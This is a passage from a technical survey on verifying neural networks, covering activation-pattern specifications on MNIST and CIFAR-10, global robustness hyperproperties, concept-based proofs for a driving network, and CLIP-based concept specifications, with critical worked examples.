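With δ = 1, only neuron a qualifies, and all five images match the pattern "a on". With δ = 0.8, neurons b and c also qualify, because each has the same state in four of the five images. The pattern becomes "a on, b off, c on", which images 1, 2 and 3 match. With δ = 0.6, d also qualifies. The pattern becomes "a on, b off, c on, d on", which only images 1 and 3 match.

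Geng and colleagues call δ a relaxing factor, which is confusing because lowering it makes the pattern stricter. Their formal definition requires a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern, but their procedure checks one neuron at a time. In the example, δ is 0.8, but only 60% of the images follow the whole pattern. They describe the procedure as approximate and leave a more exact one to future work.

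On MNIST, small changes in δ have a large effect. These totals add up their counts for the ten digits:

| δ | Test images (of 10,000) that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of a test image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Each pattern covers many neurons, and an image must match it at every one to follow it. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons in the network that Geng, Wang and colleagues studied. If each of these neurons deviated from the pattern in 1% of images, independently of the others, fewer than one image in a thousand would follow the pattern. In practice far more images follow it, partly because the deviations tend to occur in the same odd-looking images.

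### Three properties to check

A mined pattern is only a summary of training data until a verifier proves something about it. Geng and colleagues define three properties:

- **Pattern robustness:** every possible input that follows the pattern for a digit gets that digit.
- **Pattern-augmented robustness:** every input that follows the pattern and also lies within ε of a given image gets that image's digit.
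- **Non-ambiguity:** no input follows the patterns of two different digits.

Pattern robustness is the "monitored premise" described earlier, and pattern-augmented robustness is the "joint premise". Pattern robustness is much stronger because it needs no reference image and implies the augmented version for every ε.

Non-ambiguity is a sanity check. If one pattern requires a neuron to be on and another requires it to be off, no input can follow both, and the solver isn't needed. (The paper states that the property fails in this case, but evidently means that it holds.) Otherwise, the solver searches for an input that meets both sets of constraints.

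### What the solver proved about digits

Geng and colleagues took two networks from the competition, with four and six layers of 256 neurons, and used the verifier Marabou with a limit of ten minutes per question. For the training image of a 1 described above, they asked about each of the nine possible wrong answers:

| Inputs considered | Wrong answers ruled out | Counterexample found | Timed out |
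|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of the image | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within 0.2, following the δ = 1 pattern | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Within 0.2, following the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any image, following the δ = 0.99 pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is their best result. The network provably classifies every possible 784-pixel image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for 1 as a 1. This covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), none of which were used to find the pattern. Geng and colleagues believe this was the first specification for MNIST to cover a substantial fraction of unseen images.

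The 84% in the abstract applies only to the digit 1, although the abstract describes it as a share of "the data on MNIST". Over all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images (78%) follow their own digit's pattern. Geng and colleagues report a proof of pattern robustness only for the digit 1, so the answer is guaranteed for only 959 images, less than 10% of the test set.

Pattern robustness fails for at least one digit on the four-layer network. In a separate experiment, Marabou found an input that lies within 0.3 of an image of a 9 and follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for 9, but the network classifies it as a 4. The 828 test images that follow the pattern for 9 therefore can't count as proved.

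The looser patterns from δ = 1 cover 97% of the test images, but they fail the non-ambiguity check for every pair of digits. For each pair, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. Since the network can give such an input only one answer, at least one of the two patterns doesn't guarantee its digit. So at most one of the ten patterns could guarantee its digit, and the table above shows that the pattern for 1 does not.

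At δ = 0.99, non-ambiguity holds for all 45 pairs. The patterns are still very similar. Geng and colleagues found that between 83% and 91% of the neurons in each digit's pattern also belong to the pattern of the digit most like it. Non-ambiguity also doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are right. The counterexample for 9 follows the pattern for 9 and, by non-ambiguity, can't follow the pattern for 4, but the network still classifies it as 4.

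### Adding a pattern to a ball

Geng and colleagues also collected the seven MNIST questions in the 2021 competition for which someone had already found an adversarial example inside the ball, so the network is not robust on any of them in the ordinary sense. When they added the δ = 0.99 pattern, Marabou proved all seven at ε = 0.05, the largest value in the competition, and all but the image of a 9 at ε = 0.3.

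They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. At δ = 1 there was no pattern to use, presumably because no neuron had the same state for every training image in a class. They again chose seven images with known adversarial examples, and Marabou proved the following numbers of them:

| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
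|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under the competition's rule, each of these proofs shows only that the network cannot misclassify the image as the next class on the list. It does not rule out the other eight wrong classes.

Geng and colleagues point out that ε = 0.12 is ten times the previous bound and makes the ball 10^3072 times bigger. This is correct, because the image has 3,072 pixel values and each may now vary over ten times the range. But the proof applies only to the part of the ball that follows the pattern, and they report neither the size of that part nor how many CIFAR-10 test images follow the patterns. On MNIST, only 8% of the test images followed the patterns at δ = 0.90, so the three successes at ε = 0.12 may involve patterns that few real photographs follow.

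### The adversarial example is still there

As with any joint premise, these proofs don't change the networks. Where a proof succeeded, the adversarial example is still inside the ball and the network still misclassifies it, but the example doesn't match the activation pattern, so the proof doesn't cover it. The tenfold increase in the verifiable bound therefore doesn't mean the networks can withstand larger attacks.

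Geng and colleagues have a partial defence, which is that the pattern helps direct the proof towards meaningful images. A large ball contains many "garbage" images that no one would recognise as a digit, and a mistake on one of those matters less. This is somewhat convincing at ε = 0.3, where every pixel can change by almost a third of its range, but not for the competition's examples, in which no pixel changes by more than 0.05. Those images still look like the original digit to a person, so the pattern is excluding recognisable digits that the network gets wrong. The pattern for 1 also excludes 176 genuine 1s in the test set.

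A system could refuse to answer when an input breaks the pattern for its digit, but nobody knows the true digit while the network is in use. The obvious choice is to check the pattern for the digit that the network predicts. If an attacker alters a 1 so that the network predicts 8 and the image follows the pattern for 8, the system accepts it, even though the image breaks the pattern for 1.

The small network shows how this can happen. At ε = 2, the adversarial example for (1.5, −1.5) was (0, 0.5), which the network puts in class 2. There n1 is 0 and n2 is 0.05, so the example breaks the class 1 pattern "n1 on, n2 off" and follows the class 2 pattern "n1 off, n2 on". Every input that follows one of these patterns gets that pattern's class, and no input can follow both. Even so, a check that the input follows the predicted class's pattern would accept the adversarial example.

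Ruling this out requires proving that no input within ε of a genuine 1 follows the pattern for any other digit. A verifier could check this property with the same kinds of constraint, but it isn't one of the three that Geng and colleagues define.

### The network as its own standard

Geng and colleagues write that the pattern for 1 serves "as a reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST". This claim is too strong, because the pattern and the answer come from the same network. Pattern robustness shows that the later layers respond consistently to certain hidden states, but not that those states correspond to a handwritten 1.

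If someone swapped all the labels for 1 and 7 before training, the network would learn to answer "7" for images of a 1. The mining procedure would build the pattern for "7" from those same images, and the proof could succeed just as well. And if a network answered "1" for every input, any pattern would guarantee that answer.

The evidence linking the pattern to real digits is a count on test images, in which 959 of 1,135 images of a 1 follow the pattern and none of the other 8,865 images do. This evidence is good, but it is statistical and applies only to images from a similar source. The formal proof does not add to this evidence about handwriting.

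The counts do suggest that the patterns could serve as a filter that picks out typical examples. At δ = 0.99, non-ambiguity guarantees that each image follows at most one pattern, so 7,839 test images follow a pattern, and the pattern matches the label for 7,815 of them, or 99.7%. The other 2,161 images follow none. To judge the filter, one would want to compare it with the much simpler method of rejecting the network's low-confidence answers, but Geng and colleagues don't make this comparison.

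An appendix to the preprint shows the exceptions, which are test images that follow the pattern for a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues argue that these labels are wrong. Some MNIST digits are ambiguous, and the argument is reasonable when a person looks at the image and agrees. But the standard has then shifted from the pattern to the person's judgement, and the pattern has only identified an image worth checking. One of their examples is an image labelled 7 that they describe as following the verified pattern for 1. Their table lists no such image at δ = 0.99, so it probably follows the looser pattern from δ = 1, which no proof covers.

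One way to avoid the circularity is to take the specification from another source. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, a tool that derives specifications for networks in computer systems from reference algorithms. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and experts can check them against what they know of the field. This works for tasks like controlling congestion on a computer network, where conventional algorithms already exist, but reading handwriting has no comparable algorithm to serve as the reference.

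### Smaller patterns that cover more

A mined pattern includes every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not the proof needs it. Geng, Wang and colleagues look for a minimal pattern, one that a verifier can prove, but not if any neuron is removed from it. Removing a neuron cannot shrink the set of inputs that match the pattern, so a minimal pattern covers at least as many images as the original.

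Their most thorough method, Coarsen, starts with the full mined pattern. It frees one neuron at a time and calls the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free; otherwise, it goes back into the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues had removed constraints in much the same way, but started from a single input. Trying the neurons in a different order may give a smaller pattern. Coarsen also keeps a neuron if the verifier times out after five minutes, so the final pattern may contain neurons that the proof doesn't need.

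Coarsen needs one call for each neuron in the pattern. A second method, StochCoarsen, uses fewer calls by freeing many randomly chosen neurons at once. If s neurons are necessary and the method keeps each neuron with probability e^(−1/s), the chance of keeping all s is 1/e, or about 37%. That is high enough to expect a success within a few attempts, and each success shrinks the list of candidates.

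OptAdvPrune is the fastest method. It generates adversarial examples and compares their on/off states with the pattern. For the pattern "a on, b off, c on" from the five-image example, suppose an adversarial example turns on all three neurons. It differs from the pattern only at b, so it would match if the requirement on b were dropped, and b has to stay. If it also differed at c, at least one of the two would have to stay. OptAdvPrune collects all such neurons and calls the verifier only at the end. The method also shows that the neurons in a minimal pattern exclude the network's known mistakes from the claim.

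On the four-layer MNIST network, the methods gave these results, with the number of neurons in the pattern first and the share of that digit's test images that follow it second:

| Method | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751; 71.5% | 745; 70.1% | 712; 75.2% | 1 |
| Coarsen | 480; 98.8% | 491; 98.6% | 506; 97.5% | 712 to 751 |
| StochCoarsen | 532; 93.0% | 559; 93.7% | 562; 93.6% | 25 to 33 |
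| OptAdvPrune | 618; 81.3% | 630; 85.5% | 699; 84.1% | 15 to 21 |

Removing about a third of the neurons raised coverage from around 72% to over 97%. The original pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of the test images in the later paper but 84% in the earlier one, and the later paper does not explain the difference. An appendix gives results for the other digits, but several columns exactly repeat the figures for 0, 1 and 4. This looks like a copying error, so the evidence for the other digits is weak.

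The figures also depend on what the verifier proved. Geng, Wang and colleagues accept a pattern if it passes either pattern robustness or a weaker version restricted to a ball. Pattern robustness guarantees the answer for every image that follows the pattern, but the weaker version guarantees it only for those that also lie in the ball.

Their method for estimating the size of a pattern's region starts from a central training image and widens the range of each pixel until the image breaks the pattern. By this estimate, the minimal pattern for 4 covers a region a billion (10^9) times larger than the original. The region has 784 dimensions, and a box only 2.7% wider in each of them would be larger by about the same factor, so the coverage of real test images is a better guide.

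High coverage can make a pattern less informative. If a pattern guarantees its class, only inputs that the network puts in that class can follow it, so coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy on the class. In an experiment on breast cancer data, the network was 95.6% accurate on test cases, and the minimal patterns for its two classes covered 95.3% and 94.4% of them. If these patterns passed pattern robustness, they hold for nearly every case that the network gets right, so checking them on such a case adds little to the network's answer. The stricter original patterns covered only about 81%, but they were more useful for picking out typical cases. The minimal patterns may still reject strange inputs, which coverage doesn't measure.

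Patterns cover less when a class has an irregular shape. Geng, Wang and colleagues drew the region where an ACAS Xu network advises "weak left" in a head-on encounter. Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of the region. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26%, and leaving unnecessary neurons unconstrained raised this to 32%.

No verifier could handle the largest network they studied, VGG-19, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They estimated patterns from its fully connected layers, which contain 8,192 neurons, and these patterns covered about 40% of the training images in five classes. They then made 100 adversarial examples for each image they selected, and all of them broke the pattern. That pattern appears to be the one for the image's original class, which a system in use wouldn't know. The attacks also tried only to change the answer, not to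 follow a pattern, so an attack that tried to do both might do better.

### Global specifications without hidden neurons

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) states guarantees for inputs far from any known image without activation patterns, using only inputs and outputs. It states them as hyperproperties, which are claims about several runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, compares the outputs for two inputs, one of which has a higher value for some quantity.

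Robustness for all inputs has to be a hyperproperty because an arbitrary input has no known label. A violation can be detected only by comparing the classes of two nearby inputs. The simplest version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class, but only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy this. In the small network, (1, −1) gets class 1 and (0, 1) gets class 2. If you walk from one to the other in steps smaller than ε, the class has to change at some step, and the inputs on either side of that step violate the requirement.

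Boetius and Leue describe two ways to repair the definition. One limits how far the output scores may move when the input changes slightly, and allows the class to change where two scores are close. The other lets the network also answer "not robust here", and requires two nearby inputs to get the same class unless at least one of them gets that answer.

The small network satisfies a claim of the first kind. Depending on the on/off states, y1 is one of these:

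- 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2
- 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2
- 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2
- −0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2
- 0

The absolute values of the coefficients never add up to more than 1, so if neither input changes by more than ε, y1 changes by at most ε. Since y2 is always −y1, the margin between them changes by at most 2ε. This bound holds for every input, so it also answers local questions. At (1.5, −1.5) the margin is 3, so the class can't change for any ε below 1.5, the same limit given earlier for this point. The derivation uses the hidden neurons, but the bound doesn't refer to them, so it would still hold after a reordering of the neurons that would make an activation pattern meaningless.

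Boetius and Leue check a hyperproperty with an ordinary verifier by joining copies of the network into one larger network. A small hand-built network in front produces the pairs of inputs to compare, and another at the end tests whether the outputs meet the requirement. They report no experiments but point out that α,β-CROWN can already analyse such networks.

Later work restricts the guarantee to inputs for which the network is confident. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) does this, again by comparing two runs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) considers every possible input, including meaningless noise, that the network classifies with enough confidence. The confidence threshold serves much the same purpose as an activation pattern, since both exclude inputs near the boundary between classes. But anyone who can see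 the output scores can check the confidence, without access to the hidden layers.

The most recent of these methods can handle inputs almost as large as an MNIST image. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) presents TwoSAFE, a tool that proved a global guarantee for a network with 561 sensor inputs, each of which could change by 1/200 of its range. The proof succeeded with a symmetric version of the property, which requires nearby inputs to get the same class if the network is confident about both.

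Unlike the three pattern properties, this guarantees that if an attacker makes a small change to a confidently classified input and the class changes, the network can't be confident about the altered input. A system that rejects low-confidence answers will therefore catch the attack without knowing the true class.

Confidence thresholds can also make a guarantee empty, as the TwoSAFE paper warns. If the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property is true but covers nothing, like a pattern that no input can follow. Global robustness also doesn't make the network's answers correct, since a network that confidently answers 1 for every image satisfies all these versions of the property.

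## Human concepts as properties of hidden neurons: a driving network and an image classifier

A pattern mined from a network's activations has no independent link to what a person would see in the image. People can supply that link by labelling images for a concept, such as "the road bends to the right", and training a classifier to recognise the concept from the activations of the hidden neurons. Cheng and colleagues did this for their driving network from Audi.

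The Audi network, a standby system, uses direct perception. It turns a camera image straight into the next waypoint and the direction the car should face, without first locating lane markings and other vehicles as conventional driving software does. It should never steer far left when the road bends right.

### Verifying only the last layers

The concept classifier is a small neural network that reads a late hidden layer, and it has to be right on every training image.

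The verifier searches for values of that layer's neurons that make the concept classifier output "true" and the driving network's remaining layers steer far left. The classifier and the remaining layers depend on the same neurons, so a single set of constraints describes both. These constraints don't include the pixels or the earlier layers, which matters because an image can have millions of pixels.

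A short lemma justifies leaving them out. If the verifier shows that no list of real numbers at the chosen layer leads to both results, then no image does either, because every image produces some list of real numbers at that layer.

The lemma works in only one direction, as the small network from earlier shows. Suppose a concept classifier outputs "true" when n1 is at least 0.8, and the result to avoid is class 2. No input leads to both, because n1 and n2 are never on together. But if n1 and n2 can be any real numbers, the proof fails because the solver can choose n1 = 1 and n2 = 5, a combination that no input can produce, which gives y1 = −4 and y2 = 4.

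A second lemma allows a smaller set of values, as long as it includes every value an input can produce. For the small network, the set could contain all pairs in which n1 and n2 are at least zero and at most one is above zero. With that restriction, n2 must be 0 whenever n1 ≥ 0.8, and the proof succeeds.

Bound propagation can compute such a set for a deep network from the full range of every pixel. But the set must then cover images of pure noise as well as images of roads, and over-approximation can make it too coarse to prove anything.

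### Using the range seen in training

Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the set of all possible values with the range each neuron covered on the training images. On the five inputs used earlier to illustrate decision trees, n1 runs from 0 to 1 and n2 from 0 to 0.2. Within these ranges, whenever n1 is at least 0.8, the margin y1 − y2 = 2·(n1 − n2) is at least 1.2, so the network predicts class 1. The ranges still allow n1 = 1 with n2 = 0.2, which no input produces, but that combination also gives class 1, so allowing it does no harm.

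The proof is now conditional, so it needs a runtime monitor. At the input (10, −3), n1 is 5.1, which is outside the range. The network still predicts class 1, but the proof no longer guarantees that prediction.

### Why they recorded differences between neurons

Separate ranges for each neuron were often still too loose. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons in the layer.

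For example, suppose that three training images give two neighbouring neurons, a and b, the values (0, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 1.1). The ranges are then 0 to 1 for a and 0.1 to 1.1 for b. Let the steering output be a − b, where positive values mean left and anything above 0.5 counts as far left. On the training images the output is between −0.2 and −0.1, or slightly right. But the ranges also allow a = 1 with b = 0.1, which gives an output of 0.9, so the proof fails.

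On the training images, b − a stays between 0.1 and 0.2. Adding this condition removes about nine-tenths of the area that the two ranges allow, including the false counterexample. The output is then at most −0.1, so the proof succeeds.

The extra condition also makes the guarantee narrower. An image that gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 is within both ranges, but their difference is 0, so the proof doesn't cover it and the monitor has to raise a warning.

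The order of the neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so there is no reason to expect neighbours to be closely related. Comparing only neighbours seems to be a way to limit computation. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs but only 99 pairs of neighbours, and Cheng and colleagues point out that standard software can compute the differences between neighbours quickly enough for a monitor.

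### What they could and couldn't prove

The images came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany and varied in weather and in the car's lane. The late layers contained only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which after training multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. The steering requirement was also linear, so Cheng and colleagues could use mixed-integer programming to check these layers exactly.

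| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Never suggests steering far left when the road bends right | Proved, if activations stay within the training ranges |
| Never suggests steering straight when the road bends right | Not proved |
| Properties about traffic in adjacent lanes | Not proved, because the concept classifier did little better than chance |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the second proof failed mainly because of limitations in the driving network. They may be right, but the failure doesn't establish this, because a counterexample at a late layer is a list of activations that perhaps no image produces. The second property is also much harder to satisfy than the first. A road that bends only slightly requires nearly straight steering, so a small error by either the concept classifier or the driving network is enough to violate the property.

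The failure with adjacent lanes has a different cause. Cheng and colleagues explain it with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network with a large input and a small output discards information that the output doesn't need. If the waypoint doesn't depend on traffic in the next lane, the late layers can discard information about that traffic, and a classifier that reads those layers then can't recover it.

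They expect that someone could find real counterexamples to these properties by collecting more data or altering images. This makes sense if the output ignores the traffic, because adding a car to the left lane of any image for which the network suggests moving left would then make the suggestion dangerous without changing it.

### If the classifier and the driving network make the same mistake

The result for adjacent lanes also raises a doubt about the property that was proved. Suppose a shadow makes the driving network treat a right-hand bend as a left-hand one. By the late layer, the activations may be the same as for a real left-hand bend. The remaining layers then steer left, and the concept classifier, which reads the same activations, outputs "false". The theorem still holds, because it covers only images for which the classifier outputs "true", but the car has made the mistake that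 the proof was meant to rule out.

If the late layers keep little beyond what the output needs, a classifier trained on them may be detecting "the network is about to steer right". The theorem would then show little more than that the network doesn't steer far left when it is about to steer right. Cheng and colleagues don't test for this. They could collect images of right-hand bends on which the network steers badly and check whether the concept classifier still outputs "true".

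Moving the classifier to an earlier layer would make its mistakes more independent of the driving network's, but the verifier would have to analyze more layers. The mistakes of a separate network that recognises bends directly from the image would be even more independent, but the verifier would then have to analyze both networks from the pixels onwards, which Cheng and colleagues set out to avoid.

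An engineer could also enforce the rule without a proof. The concept classifier and the steering output are both available while the car is driving, so the car could reject a far-left suggestion whenever the classifier outputs "true". The proof shows in advance that this rejection will never be needed while activations stay within the training ranges. Neither the proof nor the rejection rule helps when the classifier misses a bend.

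### What a miss probability leaves out

Taken literally, the assumption of perfect generalization covers images of random noise, for which "does the road bend right?" has no answer. It also requires that no two images with different answers produce the same activations at the chosen layer, because the classifier could not tell them apart.

Cheng and colleagues offer the statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ for cases where the assumption fails. They divide images into four groups, which are shown here with invented percentages:

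| | Road bends right | Road doesn't bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs "true" | α = 19% | β = 3% |
| Classifier outputs "false" | γ = 1% | 77% |

The proof covers the first row. The β images are false alarms, which don't weaken the guarantee because the proof just covers more images than it needed to. The γ images are missed bends.

The guarantee of 1 − γ = 99% is a share of all images, most of which don't show a bend. In this example 20% of images show a bend, so the proof misses one bend in 20. If only 1% of images showed a bend and the classifier missed every one, the guarantee would still be 99%, although the proof would cover no bends. The share of bends that the classifier misses, γ/(α + γ), would be more informative.

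Cheng and colleagues don't report a value for γ, and showing that it is very small would take a lot of labelled data. If a test on 3,000 randomly chosen images found no missed bends, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that γ is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a car that processes ten images a second would miss a bend every 100 seconds on average. The estimate would also apply only to roads like those in the test.

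The assumption about training ranges is easier to check while the network is in use. If a different road or unusual weather pushes a neuron outside its range, a monitor can detect this by comparing the neuron's value with the range's limits. No similar check can detect a missed bend, because that would require knowing whether the road actually bends.

### Writing concepts in words

Training a concept classifier requires labelled images for each new concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this labelling by using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

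CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In the version Mangal and colleagues used, each encoder turns its input into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. Training makes an image's embedding point in nearly the same direction as its caption's embedding. The text "a photo containing a metallic object" therefore gives a direction for "metallic" without any labelled images. For each concept, the researchers averaged the embeddings of dozens of such captions.

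They also designed a specification language called Con_spec, which has two basic kinds of statement:

- predict(truck) means that the network classifies the image as a truck.
- wheels > ears means that the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than "ears".

Users can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" is meant to check that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons. Users can also state that an image contains a concept, which is defined to mean that the concept is stronger than all the others. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare the concept only with those that are irrelevant to the image.

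The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the concept's direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a two-dimensional example, suppose "wheels" has direction (1, 0) and "ears" has direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. An image with embedding (3, 1) has a cosine of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with "wheels" and 2.6/√10 ≈ 0.82 with "ears", so wheels > ears.

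Both cosines have the same divisor, √10, which is the length of the image's embedding, so it doesn't affect which cosine is larger. For an embedding (z1, z2), wheels > ears means z1 > 0.6·z1 + 0.8·z2, or z1 > 2·z2. Comparing two cosines therefore gives a linear inequality, which a solver can handle easily, even though the cosine itself isn't linear.

### Connecting CLIP to another network

Mangal and colleagues wanted to verify ResNet18, an image classifier. They used a trained copy from the developers of RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, annotated for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly.

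They split ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 activations, and a single linear layer, the head, which turns those activations into a class. They then fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus constants) from these activations to CLIP's 512-number embedding of the same image.

This map turns "wheels > ears" into a linear inequality on ResNet18's hidden activations, which makes it an internal property. Mangal and colleagues prove that a specification holds for ResNet18 on a set of images exactly when it holds for the head on the embeddings those images produce. The verifier therefore doesn't have to analyze either encoder.

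Unlike the lemma for the driving network, this theorem holds in both directions, but only with the exact set of embeddings. Nobody knows how to describe the embeddings of all realistic photographs, so Mangal and colleagues used boxes, which give a range for each of the 512 activations.

### What the solver found

They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 comparisons in which the relevant attribute should be stronger. The ten classes gave 522 comparisons in total. They tried to verify only those that held for more than 95% of training images.

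In these specifications, "predict(truck)" is the premise and the concept comparison is the conclusion. The solver looked for a point in the box where the head predicts a truck but the comparison fails. Each search took at most a few seconds. Most of the comparisons failed, so Mangal and colleagues also measured how badly a comparison could fail within the box.

They built the boxes for each class in three ways:

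- from all images that ResNet18 puts in the class
- from only those that it puts there correctly
- from smaller groups of images that share a neuron pattern, found with the method of Gopinath and colleagues (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars)

The worst violations were smaller in the second kind of box than in the first, and smaller again in the third. Mangal and colleagues take this as a sign that ResNet18 follows the specifications more closely where it classifies correctly. The trend is weak evidence for that, because the second kind of box always lies inside the first and the worst violation can't increase when a box shrinks, so the same trend would appear for any network.

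Three of the pattern boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every comparison. Each of these boxes contained only one input, so each proof covered a single point. Other boxes satisfied some comparisons and violated others. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

They also tried to verify CLIP itself as a classifier, and the solver found a counterexample in every case. Here the boxes extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations on either side of the average embedding for a class, and the worst violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

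Even the largest of these boxes may contain the embeddings of few real images. If the 512 numbers in an embedding were independent and followed a bell curve, fewer than one embedding in ten billion would be within 2 standard deviations of the average on all of them. Real embeddings are correlated, so the true share is probably higher, but Mangal and colleagues don't report it. They acknowledge that the boxes may be too permissive, and the counterexamples could be points that no photograph produces.

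### What has to be true of CLIP

A proof of "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" compares two numbers computed from hidden activations. Any conclusion about wheels requires assuming that the caption direction for "wheels" matches what people mean by the word, and that its strength is comparable with that of "ears". Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation.

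The check measured how often the expected comparisons held for test images of each class. Most held consistently for trucks, except those involving "text". But this can't distinguish a direction for "wheels" from a direction for "vehicle", because either would be stronger than "ears" on nearly every picture of a truck. A more convincing test would use the attribute annotations in RIVAL10 to compare trucks whose wheels are visible with trucks whose wheels are hidden.

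Another assumption is that the map between the networks is accurate. On test images, it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, and some of the remaining 21% could matter for a particular concept. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that CLIP classifies correctly directly from the image. ResNet18 classifies it as a ship, and so does CLIP's classifier when it receives ResNet18's embedding through the map.

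They present this example as evidence that the map doesn't align the two networks perfectly. But the map could also have worked correctly and passed on a mistake that ResNet18's encoder had already made. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) interpret such cases the second way and use them to locate faults. Of 145 test images that ResNet18 got wrong and CLIP got right, they attributed 61 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

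To test this method, they damaged parts of ResNet18. When they randomised weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head, which is largely right. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it attributed 3,064 errors to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. So the map doesn't reliably show where a mistake comes from.

Hu and colleagues also changed each pixel value in the test images by at most 8/255, which reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Among the altered images that ResNet18 misclassified as trucks, most of the comparisons expected for trucks held. A network can therefore satisfy "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" on a picture that isn't of a truck, because the alteration has changed the hidden activations that represent wheels along with the predicted class. The concept and the output can also be wrong together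 when the driving network misses a bend.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, gave the map a harder test by sending embeddings to CLIP and back. They measured the strength of "horns" with a separate classifier trained on labelled images:

| Network | Original | After the round trip | After erasing "horns" in CLIP and returning |
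|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

In VGG19, a larger image classifier, "horns" lost more than half its strength when mapped to CLIP and back. If the map were faithful, erasing the concept in CLIP should also have brought its strength close to zero in the original network. Canizales and colleagues count the erasure test as passed because the strength fell, but for ResNet18 more than half of the original value remained.

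They use the maps to find the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a network's prediction for a given image, or whose removal changes it. Each set explains the prediction for one image, and they combine these explanations to describe how the network behaves on a group of images. Their fastest checks for sufficient sets assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. Without that assumption, a vocabulary of 300 concepts could require checking 2^300 combinations.

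Some of the explanations found for CLIP make little sense to a person. For example, one set of concepts for pictures of ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". CLIP might rely on something like "sausage", or the caption direction for that word might respond to some other feature of the pictures, and the method can't easily distinguish the two cases. Better training might make the directions more accurate, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out to prove that an ideal CLIP embedding space is impossible even in a simplified world.

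### Searching for violations instead of proving there are none

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) criticise both approaches. They argue that CLIP's captions can be ambiguous and may not separate concepts that look similar, such as a circle and an octagon. They also object to reading concepts from a single layer, since simple visual features may be clearest in early layers and fade later. The failure to detect traffic in adjacent lanes fits this objection. They criticise Cheng and colleagues' specification because it needs an additional neural network and isn't broken down into simpler concepts.

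They instead attach a simple linear classifier for each concept at whichever layer suits it, trained on a small set of labelled images. They then search for small changes to an image that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Suppose the classifiers give an altered image a score of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", while the network gives "stop sign" a score of 0.3. One way to score the violation is to multiply 0.9, 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, which gives about 0.5. An ordinary attack algorithm can then adjust the pixels to increase this number.

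This search can find problems that an ordinary attack, which looks only for a wrong class, would miss. For the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign", it could find an image that the network still labels as a stop sign although the octagon classifier no longer detects an octagon. The octagon classifier may be wrong rather than the network, so a person has to check the image.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, extended this work with experiments on image classifiers and on a security-related task involving program code. They report that retraining on the altered inputs made networks about as robust as ordinary adversarial training did, and removed biases such as reliance on irrelevant features more effectively. The method only searches near known examples, so failing to find a violation doesn't prove that the rule holds.

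## Checking activations while the network runs

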